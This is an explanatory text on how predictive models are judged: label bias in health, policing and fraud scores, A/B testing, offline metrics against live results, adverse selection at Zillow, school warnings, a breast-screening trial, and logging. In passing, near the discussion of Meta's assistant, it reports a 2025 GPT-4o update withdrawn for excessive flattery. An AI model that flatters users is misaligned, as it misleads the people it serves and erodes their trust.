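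No test scored on the label can detect this, because the test uses only the sum of target and error. If people in group B really did need $2,000 less care, the stored data would look exactly the same. A better model doesn't help either, since it learns the error along with the target. (An error that averages the same in both groups at each score makes the model less accurate but doesn't favour either group.)

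Flag rates differ here, at 40% in group A and 20% in group B, but an analyst who trusted the label would attribute this to the difference in spending. Equalizing the rates would work in this example only because the groups have the same needs and the error is the same for everyone in group B. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that in simulations of lending with biased labels, equal flag rates fully removed the disparities only when the bias was a simple uniform shift. Other fairness constraints failed regardless of how the bias arose, because they depended on the biased label.

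### Health spending as a label for need

Care-management programmes give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such scores covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the score's inputs, its label and the patients' later health records. The score used one year's insurance claims to predict total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race as an input. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme,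 and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score looked fair when judged against its label, patients' later costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A check of flag rates might have suggested that the score favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile.

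The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Tests also showed higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores.

Differences in spending explain the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that poverty can still limit access to care through problems with transport, work and childcare. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them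 a Black doctor.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure measures the size of the bias, but it is a poor forecast of whom a better model would select, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no model would have in advance. It also swapped patients only between races, never replacing a healthy White patient with a sicker White one.

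Doctors' judgment corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. Each row of the table below describes the patients whom one model placed above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

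| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its developers had trained it to find, but these differences were modest, while the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions also barely reduced the share of avoidable costs identified (from 18.7% to 18.2%), which matters because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

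The researchers sent their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This figure probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the teams judged the new label by a measure of health and health was part of the index. Even so, the new label removed most of the measured bias without giving the model any information about race.

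### What later studies of these scores found

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the score using the synthetic records that Obermeyer's team released, which were generated from the originals. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. However, they were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier patients.

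The score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients', and Modenesi and colleagues found two reasons. First, the score underestimated the conditions of very ill patients of both races, and Black patients were more likely to be in that group (49% of their records, compared with 33% for White patients). Second, within that group, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. Correcting the score for all very ill patients would help with the first problem but leave the second.

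The team also trained two models that differed only in their label. The model trained on health had a much smaller racial gap, of 0.13 conditions. The model trained on cost also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that an audit of race alone would have missed. The gap between women and men was only 0.11 in the commercial score. These figures come from synthetic records, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in real patients.

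A model that avoids cost as a label can still perform unequally across groups. UC Davis Health wanted to reduce unplanned visits, so it trained its care-management model to predict hospital admissions and emergency visits. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's predicted probabilities of hospitalisation were still too low for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients compared with White patients. An ordinary calibration check can find a gap like this because it compares predicted hospitalisations with recorded ones, but it does not test whether admissions represent need equally well in each group.

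A model that predicts cost more accurately can also reproduce differences in spending more faithfully. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) describes Franklin, a model built to help set payments to insurers under Medicare, the US programme mainly for people over 65. Among Black patients, Franklin explained 48% of the variation in costs (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 14% for the current formula. It also placed 15.8% of Black patients in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under the current formula. For Hispanic patients, the share rose from 12.2% to 22.9%. Both of Franklin's shares closely match actual spending.

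Cost is easier to defend as a target here because the payments are meant to cover what insurers will spend. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that minority patients have lower spending at similar clinical risk. Matching payments more closely to spending could therefore give insurers less money to care for patients who already receive too little care.

### Arrests and fraud

When arrests stand in for crimes, the group with the more complete record is harmed, unlike in the spending case, where an incomplete record harms the group it describes. In the United States, that group tends to be Black people, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods. Each offence that doesn't lead to an arrest is an error of −1, and these errors are rarer in the closely watched group. Its members will therefore have committed fewer crimes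 on average than other people with the same score, but a court that uses the score will treat them as equally dangerous.

Sometimes every record is correct but the label includes cases it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a UK system for detecting benefit fraud. The Department for Work and Pensions labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Each honest mistake is then an error of +1 in the label, and a group that finds the forms harder to fill in will look more fraudulent. Independent investigations later found that the system made more errors for some groups, including groups defined by age and disability, although this alone doesn't show that honest mistakes were the cause.

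The remedies differ too. A benefits agency can ask its investigators to record why each claim was wrong, and retrain the model on the deliberate cases. Police can't go back and record offences that nobody reported, so an analyst would need a source that doesn't depend on policing, such as a survey of crime victims.

### How to check a label

The same steps apply in any field where a second measure of the target exists.

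1. **State the real target.** For care management, this is how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, so even a perfect measure of need would be a proxy, and only a live trial could test the assumption.
2. **List the available measures of it.** For each one, note who records it and whom it might miss. At least one should come from a different process than the label does, as blood pressure does from billing.
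3. **Compare groups at equal scores.** Divide people into narrow bands by score, then calculate the average of each measure for each group within each band. The bands near the threshold matter most, because small changes in score there decide who is selected. The programme itself can distort this comparison if it has already improved the health of the people it selected. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.
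4. **Retrain on the alternatives.** Keep the inputs and method the same, so that any change comes from the label.
5. **Compare who is selected.** Give each model the same number of places, and report each group's share along with how much of every measure the selected patients account for.

Checking the target doesn't necessarily require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used health-care claims to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, and found that 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased label.

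Coston proposes a formal test for a related worry, that a model is really predicting something it shouldn't, such as race. The test compares the model's errors in predicting one or more acceptable measures of the target with its errors in predicting the forbidden variable. A model passes if it clearly predicts every acceptable measure better than the forbidden variable. In an example based on admissions, the model passed for gender, but the test could not establish the same for race.

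Passing this test does not rule out label bias, and Coston stresses that it is not a fairness test. The care-management score was barely related to race, with an average percentile of 52 for Black patients and 50 for White patients. It was unfair because those averages should have been much further apart.

### The objection that every label is a proxy

One objection is that chronic conditions are a proxy too. A condition enters the record only after a patient sees a doctor who diagnoses it, so unequal access to care may distort this label as it does spending.

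*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this can be, using data from 186,449 participants in UK Biobank. This long-running health study tested everyone's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Among participants whose results were in the range for a disease, the share with no diagnosis or treatment on record was 19% for diabetes, 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

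The researchers then trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test. When they tested the tenth of people with the highest scores, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer cases than models trained on the blood results. For diabetes, the difference came entirely from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their undiagnosed cases, while the model trained on blood results found 89%. However, the model trained on blood results selected 74% of undiagnosed non-white participants, and only about 3% of those selected had a result in the diabetes range.

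The blood test is also imperfect because it measures HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar that may run higher in South Asian and Black people than in others with the same blood sugar. Some of the extra cases may therefore not be real.

Every label contains some error, but an analyst can still find bias by comparing measures with different sources of error, since they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. HbA1c may overstate diabetes among Black patients, but that can't explain why Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more chronic conditions than other patients with the same risk score. If spending were the accurate measure of need, all these other measures would have to be wrong in the same direction.

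This argument is weaker when the measures share a source. Counts of diagnoses, prescriptions and clinic visits all miss people who never see a doctor, so agreement among these counts is weak evidence. An analyst also cannot assume that poor access to care always hides illness in disadvantaged groups. In UK Biobank, doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white and more deprived participants, even after researchers accounted for its severity.

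The check is impossible without a second measure. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias in the recorded outcome it is applied to. An organisation without a second measure can collect a better measure for a random sample, for instance by giving randomly chosen patients a blood test regardless of their records.

When two measures disagree, the data alone may not show which one to use. Jeong and colleagues trained four anaemia models on different labels. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low. A clinic looking for untreated anaemia should judge its model by haemoglobin tests, but a clinic estimating how many diagnosed patients it will have to treat could reasonably use diagnoses.

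## Testing whether a better score brings better results

Suppose a hospital has checked its sepsis label and found a new model that predicts it better than the old one. Stored records can't show whether the new model would help patients. The usual way to find out is an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly assigns users or cases to two versions and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, analysts can attribute the difference to the version.

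### Releasing a system in stages

A cautious hospital first runs the model without showing staff the scores, as Mass General Brigham did. This can reveal late or missing inputs and false alarms, but not whether using the scores makes anyone better off.

The hospital then switches the alert on for a small, randomly chosen share of cases. Assigning individual patients gives the most precise comparison, but a nurse who receives an alert about one patient may also watch the next bed more closely, which shrinks the measured difference. Assigning whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and tend to have similar results.

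Before the trial starts, the hospital should name one *primary outcome*, the result that will decide whether the system has succeeded. If it tested 20 unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% level, a useless alert would have a 64% chance of appearing to change at least one. Airbnb uses a single outcome for its location search, according to *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026). It counts guests who book a home and don't cancel during the experiment, so bookings that guests soon cancel add little to a model's score.

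Trials of small improvements have to be very large. *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024) describes even a 0.2% rise in this outcome as difficult to achieve. If 5% of visitors book, such a rise would bring the rate to 5.01%, and a trial would need about 75 million visitors in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A hospital would hope for a bigger effect but has far fewer patients. To detect a fall in sepsis deaths from 20% to 17%, it would need about 2,600 sepsis patients in each arm, which means 64,000 encounters at Michigan's base rate.

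*Guardrail measures* are results that must not get worse while the primary outcome improves. For a sepsis alert, they might include unnecessary antibiotic courses and alerts per nurse. Speed is a common guardrail for websites. Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) report in *150 successful machine learning models* that the travel site Booking.com lost about 0.5% of its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, when it deliberately slowed its responses by about 30%. A model that is more accurate but slower could therefore lose bookings overall.

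Google's engineering guide says, in *Slow Growth and Optimization and Complex models*, that a launch decision is easy only when every metric improves or holds steady. But a small trial can easily miss a real decline. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how much worse a metric may get, and launch the alert only if the confidence interval excludes anything worse. Suppose it would accept one extra unnecessary antibiotic course per 100 patients, and the trial's interval runs from 0.5 fewer to 1.8 more. The alert has then not passed, even though the trial found no significant increase.

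The hospital also needs results for each group, which take many more patients. Group B makes up a fifth of the invented hospital's patients, so detecting a difference between the two groups' benefits takes about six times as many patients as detecting an overall benefit of the same size (1/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 6.25). Most trials can detect only very large differences of this kind. The hospital could enrol extra patients from group B or set a guardrail for that group alone. It should at least publish group B's result with its confidence interval, because "no significant difference between groups" may only mean that the trial was too small.

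Finally, the hospital needs a rule for when to stop the trial. An analyst who checks the results ten times at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant difference, has about a 19% chance of finding one even if the alert has no effect. A rule fixed in advance can keep that risk at 5%, for example by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five equally spaced checks. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

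Even a well-run trial can give a wrong estimate of the effect of a full release if the two versions compete for a shared resource. Suppose alerts in half the wards keep a hospital's rapid response team busy, so patients in the other wards wait longer. The alert will look more effective than it would be if every ward had it. Statisticians call this *interference*. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* estimates that, on one travel website, ignoring interference could bias the measured effect of a ranking algorithm by as much as 15% for clicks and 29% for bookings.

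### What Booking.com found in 2019

Booking.com had about 150 models in use when Bernardi and colleagues compared offline gains with live results. Each of the 23 comparisons tested a new model against one that had proved valuable in an earlier trial. (Some summaries give 46 comparisons, which is the number of models compared.) The offline measure was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank for rankers. Mean reciprocal rank is higher when the right item appears nearer the top of a list. The live measure was conversion.

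The correlation between the two gains was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from roughly −0.45 to 0.27, so a bigger offline gain did not reliably bring more bookings. With only 23 comparisons, though, a modest positive relationship remains possible. The study is also weak evidence about first versions, because every new model had to beat one that already worked. Bernardi and colleagues found that projects that introduced machine learning tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects.

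They suggested several reasons for the lack of a relationship. The old model may already have captured most of the available value. The two models may agree so often that few users see any difference. Very accurate predictions can also unsettle people. And a model can become too good at raising a proxy such as clicks. Data Science Central's *Surprise* quotes an example in which a model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. Users clicked, presumably to compare them, but having so many near-identical choices eventually hurt conversion. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

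Limiting a trial to users whom the two models would treat differently partly solves the problem of models that agree too often. Motohashi's slides explaining the paper, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), describe a model with 80% accuracy and a replacement that corrects half of its errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two disagree in only 15% of cases (10% + 5%), so including everyone in the trial would dilute the effect to 15% of its size and require nearly seven times as much traffic. *Learning to Match* (2018) explains that Booking.com therefore excluded users whom both models would treat the same.

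Other companies' results were mixed. Jannach and Jugovac (2019), in *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, reviewed studies that tested the same recommendation algorithms both offline and with users. In most of them, the algorithm that was most accurate offline was not the most successful with users. Jannach and Jugovac concluded that each business has to check for itself how offline measures relate to success with users, not that offline measures are useless.

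The marketplace Etsy did check, by running live tests of models already known to have good or bad offline results. *An Ensemble-based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (2017) reports that AUC improvements of more than 1% consistently brought significantly more clicks. The model was also trained to predict clicks, which probably made agreement easier. Booking.com was trying to increase bookings, which are a step beyond clicks.

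### Newer tests of offline measures

In a 2024 experiment at OTTO, a German online shop, Wilm and Normann measured how clicks and orders can diverge (*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, 2025). They trained a single recommendation model that could favour clicks or orders to different degrees, randomly split users into five groups, and gave each group a different setting. Over two weeks, they recorded about 26.5 million impressions (displays of a recommendation).

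Wilm and Normann's main offline measure was Recall@20, the share of test cases in which the item a shopper clicked next was among the model's top 20. A 1% rise in Recall@20 predicted 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. They also calculated how many of the clicked items in the model's top 20 were later ordered. Multiplying this by Recall@20 gave a measure that predicted units sold.

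A shop could use the combined measure to choose which settings to test next. The evidence for it comes from 26.5 million impressions but is still narrow, because the offline measures took only five values, all from the same model. It is still unknown whether the combined measure would correctly rank two differently built models.

A recommendation system can also become more accurate yet show people less valuable items. *Impression Share Prediction* (Malmir, Nassif and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at Meta, where models compete to fill space with content meant to earn clicks, video views or other actions. Two models with the same AUC can have very different score distributions and so win different auctions. If a more accurate model wins more impressions for a low-value goal, total value may fall.

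Malmir and colleagues tried to predict these shifts before a trial. For models already in its training data, a random forest (a standard method) had 49% less error than always guessing the average. For new models in their first hour of live use, the closest available stand-in for an offline test, its error was about 20% larger than that of guessing the average. A second method, which used two hours of recent auction data, had 22% less error than guessing the average. But it also used scores from the new model's earliest live traffic, so the team has not yet shown that it works fully offline.

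Automated research makes the shortage of live trials worse. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that completed 636 experiments on recommendation models in about 25 days. Of these, 560 beat the offline baseline, although an AUC gain of just over one millionth was enough to count. The paper gives live results for far fewer changes. Agents can produce offline improvements much faster than a company can test them on users, so choosing which ones to test matters more.

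### Diagnosing an offline measure that fails

Meta has the same shortage of trial capacity for its conversational assistant, where each live test takes seven days. In Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a Meta team built an offline score to predict which changes would increase user engagement. They treat such a score as a chain of three layers, and check them in this order when it fails:

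1. Does the label represent the live outcome? Their label was whether a user came back within six hours of a session, while the live outcome was engagement over seven days.
2. Does the classifier trained on that label respond to real differences in how new assistants behave? High accuracy on old conversations doesn't establish this.
3. Do the test conversations, and the way the team combines and adjusts their scores, preserve the differences that appear in live trials?

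The order matters because a later layer can't correct an error in an earlier one. For instance, if the label is wrong, adding more test conversations gives a more precise measurement of the wrong thing.

Li and colleagues then combined the classifier's score with a few other facts known before launch, including whether the new assistant's underlying model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the current assistant's. They fixed the formula and applied it to 113 later comparisons from eight live experiments. A prediction counted as correct if the live experiment found a significant effect in the same direction.

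| Comparison | Classifier score alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Different capability tiers (35) | 1 correct, 31 in the wrong direction | 33 correct, 0 in the wrong direction |
| Same tier (78) | 23 correct, 0 in the wrong direction | 25 correct, 0 in the wrong direction |

Nearly all the improvement came from comparisons across tiers, and earlier experiments had shown that the tier information corrected the direction. The combined score therefore helps avoid one serious mistake, but it is not clearly better than the classifier at choosing between two versions of similar capability, which was the more common comparison.

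The diagnosis is also incomplete because Li and colleagues made their correction in the third layer without separately validating the first two, so the label or the classifier may still be at fault. They recommend using the score only to decide which versions to test first, and relying on live experiments for the decision to launch. Those experiments measure engagement, which can differ from what is good for users. A 2025 GPT-4o update, for example, passed its A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it for being too flattering.

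### When sellers choose which offers to accept

An offline score can also mislead because other people decide which predictions lead to results. Suppose a company uses a model to estimate what houses are worth and offers their owners that amount. Of 300 houses each worth $300,000, the model values 100 correctly, undervalues 100 by $20,000 and overvalues 100 by $20,000, so its average error is zero. But the owners have a better idea of what their houses are worth and accept high offers more often, so the company overpays on average for the houses it buys.

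| Offer | Offers made | Accepted | Paid above true value, per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | 100 | 10 | −$20,000 |
| $300,000 | 100 | 30 | $0 |
| $320,000 | 100 | 80 | $20,000 |
| All | 300 | 120 | $11,667 on average |

The company overpays by $11,667 per house, or $1.4 million in total, even though its model is right on average. Economists call this *adverse selection*. A small live trial comparing purchase and resale prices would reveal the problem, but an offline test on all 300 houses would not.

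Lowering the offers helps less than one might expect. If the company takes $10,000 off every offer, the offers are $30,000 too low, $10,000 too low and $10,000 too high. Suppose owners accept 0, 20 and 55 of these offers, respectively. The company now buys only 75 houses and still overpays by an average of $4,667 per house.

A more accurate model does better. If its errors were $10,000 instead of $20,000 and owners responded in the same way, the company would buy 105 houses and overpay by $3,333 each. But the average error doesn't show how much money the company will make.

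### Does selection explain Zillow's losses?

Zillow, a US property website, also ran a business that bought and resold houses. In November 2021, it announced it would close the business. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. Rich Barton, the chief executive at the time, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Commentators have often blamed adverse selection instead.

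Zillow almost certainly faced some selection, since owners could refuse an offer and knew things about their houses that the model didn't include. But selection should cost money in every quarter, and Zillow had earned more per house than it planned that spring. It then bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second, while price growth was slowing. Its rival Opendoor faced a similar selection problem in the same market but reported a gross profit of about $200 million for that quarter.

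Zillow's own pricing decisions may explain the difference. A shareholder lawsuit alleged that the company had raised its model's prices to buy more houses. If so, its offers were not right on average, and the example above describes only part of what happened. Selection could still have made things worse when the market turned, because owners may notice falling demand before it appears in the completed sales used to train a model.

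The best test would compare the houses Zillow bought with houses whose owners turned Zillow down and later sold to someone else. If Zillow had overestimated the value of the houses it bought by much more, selection would be an important cause. Zillow's announcement included no such comparison. The public evidence supports selection as a contributing cause, but not as the main one.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin schools

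Predictions can also be accurate without changing outcomes much. Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a system that estimates how likely each student in grades 5 to 8 is to graduate from high school on time. Counsellors mainly use it to decide which new ninth-graders to help first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data. About 97% of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk.

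Wisconsin did not assign the ratings at random, so the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system assigns each student a risk category based on which side of a fixed threshold their continuous score falls. Students just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but only those on one side are rated high-risk. If the rating leads schools to help students, graduation rates should jump at the threshold.

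The researchers estimated that a high-risk rating raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. The results are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with a 5% increase, which would be well worth having. The estimate applies only to students near the threshold. Results were similar when the researchers looked only at schools that actively used the system.

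Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere were also disappointing. Perdomo and colleagues describe a US Department of Education trial in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on its other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. Many of those schools struggled to implement the system. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

One explanation is that schools lacked the money or guidance to act on the warnings. Another, suggested by Perdomo and colleagues, is that individual predictions may add little to what the state already knows. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. Within a school, students' test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to whether they graduated. The researchers argue that directing help to students by school and district would work about as well as using individual scores.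 Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach would also be much easier to act on.

Organisations can usefully compare any risk score with a simple rule that costs almost nothing, as well as with an older model. In Wisconsin, the result depends partly on how segregated the state's schools are, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming it would be the same in a place like New York City.

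### A breast screening trial that confirmed a benefit

The MASAI trial in Sweden is an example of stronger evidence. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read most of the lower-risk images, and two read the highest-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

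In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the standard arm, an increase of 29%. The false positive rate was about the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The result was encouraging but ambiguous, because some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm.

The primary outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment is due. These include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more dangerous. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI arm (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the standard arm (1.76 per 1,000).

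The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI system if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they could. The ratio corresponds to 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval also includes an increase, so the trial did not show a reduction. It did show that radiologists could do far less reading and find more cancers without a large rise in the number missed, though it did not test whether fewer women died.

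MASAI succeeded partly because the software changed a specific decision, how many radiologists read each image, and because the screening programme already had a way to treat the cancers it found. Schools in Wisconsin received warnings but had to work out for themselves what to decide and how to help students. The Swedish result comes from one system in one country's screening programme, and a clinic with less experienced radiologists might see a different effect.

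### More code and fewer careful reviews

Organisations that adopt AI tools often judge them by how much work gets done, but this measure can also fail to reflect what they want. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes that it accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers.

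By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Only part of this increase came from each developer's own use of AI, according to He and colleagues. When they compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that using AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. The company did not randomise who used AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

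People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although the public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the additional pull requests included many new features and bug fixes. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues treat this as evidence that people weren't gaming the target, but note that it doesn't show whether the added code was worth having.

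The downside was less human code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Meanwhile, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat.

That last figure is reassuring as a guardrail, but a reversal happens only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were looking closely. Problems such as code that nobody understands may also take years to become expensive. A company that tracked only merged pull requests and reversals would have missed the change.

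Reviewers elsewhere have also been commenting less on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Comments fell on both kinds of change, so AI-written code can't be the whole explanation, although busier reviewers may have had less time for everything.

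In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The 180% is the largest increase they found, so the typical gap may be smaller. Even so, a company that counted code changes would greatly overestimate the increase in its software releases, and if it counted releases, it would overestimate the increase in use.

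One likely reason is that writing code is only one step in making software. If someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use the product, faster coding leaves more work waiting at the other steps. Some of the extra code may also have improved existing products without increasing releases or downloads.

### When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term one

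Few organisations can wait years for the outcome they want, so trials often use a *surrogate outcome*, an earlier measure used in place of a later one. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for a good surrogate. Once analysts know its value for a person, knowing which version of the system that person received should not help them predict the later outcome any better. In practice, this means that the surrogate must predict the outcome and that the system must affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

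A measure that correlates with better outcomes can improve without the outcomes improving. Suppose sepsis patients who receive antibiotics sooner are more likely to survive, and a randomised trial shows that an alert speeds up antibiotics. The alert may still fail to save lives if it mainly speeds up treatment for patients whom doctors were about to treat anyway. It could also cause harm that isn't reflected in the time to antibiotics for sepsis patients. The alert in the Michigan example wrongly flagged about 1,630 of every 10,000 encounters. If a fifth of those flags led to antibiotics, about 326 patients would be exposed to side effects for no benefit.

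Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a live experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug made search results much worse. Searches per user rose by 10% and revenue per user by 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Both measurements were correct, but treating them as signs of a better search engine would have been a mistake, since users who keep getting poor results are likely to leave. Microsoft preferred to count how often people came back.

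Some harms also build up too slowly for a short trial to detect. For example, an app might test more frequent notifications on 1,000 people, with another 1,000 as a control group. The notifications might raise weekly visits from 2.0 to 2.2 per person but also raise the share of people who quit each month from 2% to 3%. A two-week trial would show a 10% gain in visits and only about five extra departures, which analysts could easily mistake for chance. After a year, 694 people would remain in the notification group and 785 in the control group. The notification group would then make about 1,530 visits a week in total, compared with about 1,570 for the control group.

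The best evidence for a surrogate comes from past trials that measured both the surrogate and the long-term outcome. If versions that improved the surrogate more also tended to improve the long-term outcome more, that is some evidence that the surrogate works for similar changes. It is much weaker evidence for a new kind of change, which may affect people in a different way. A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once developers optimise for it, as happened when Booking.com's model learned to attract clicks with similar hotels.

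An organisation without such a record can start one by keeping a small random share of users on the old version after launch. It can then compare the two groups after six months or a year to see whether the early gain lasted. If the new version is better, this delays the benefit for some people. That delay is hard to justify for a treatment already shown to save lives, but it is usually acceptable for a change to a search page.

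## Collecting outcomes once the system influences them

To tell whether a released system still works, an organisation has to find out what happened to the people the system scored. An outcome may take years to arrive, it may go unrecorded, or staff may change it by acting on the score. These problems have different remedies, but all the remedies need records that the organisation can't reconstruct later.

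### What to log for each decision

The log should cover every case, including those the system doesn't flag.

| Record | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they stood at the time | Staff later correct and complete the files, so today's version may contain information the model never had |
| Score | Lets the analyst recalculate sensitivity and PPV at other thresholds |
| Model version | Separates a change in the model from a change in the patients |
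| Threshold | Raising it lowers sensitivity even if nothing else changes |
| Human response, including overrides | Shows whether anyone saw the flag and followed it |
| Action and its time | Shows whose outcome the action could have altered |
| Outcome, with its date and source | Separates cases found because of a flag from those found independently |

With such a log, an analyst who finds that sensitivity fell in May can check whether the hospital raised its threshold that month before blaming drift. For alerts that a clinician reviews, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) also lists whether the alert arrived, whether anyone acknowledged it, and how much work it created.

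The EU AI Act's Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It takes effect in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as policing and welfare, and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. For remote biometric identification, which includes police face search, the minimum log covers the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. This minimum leaves out the images from searches that found no match, so an auditor couldn't use it to estimate how often the system missed someone who was in the database.

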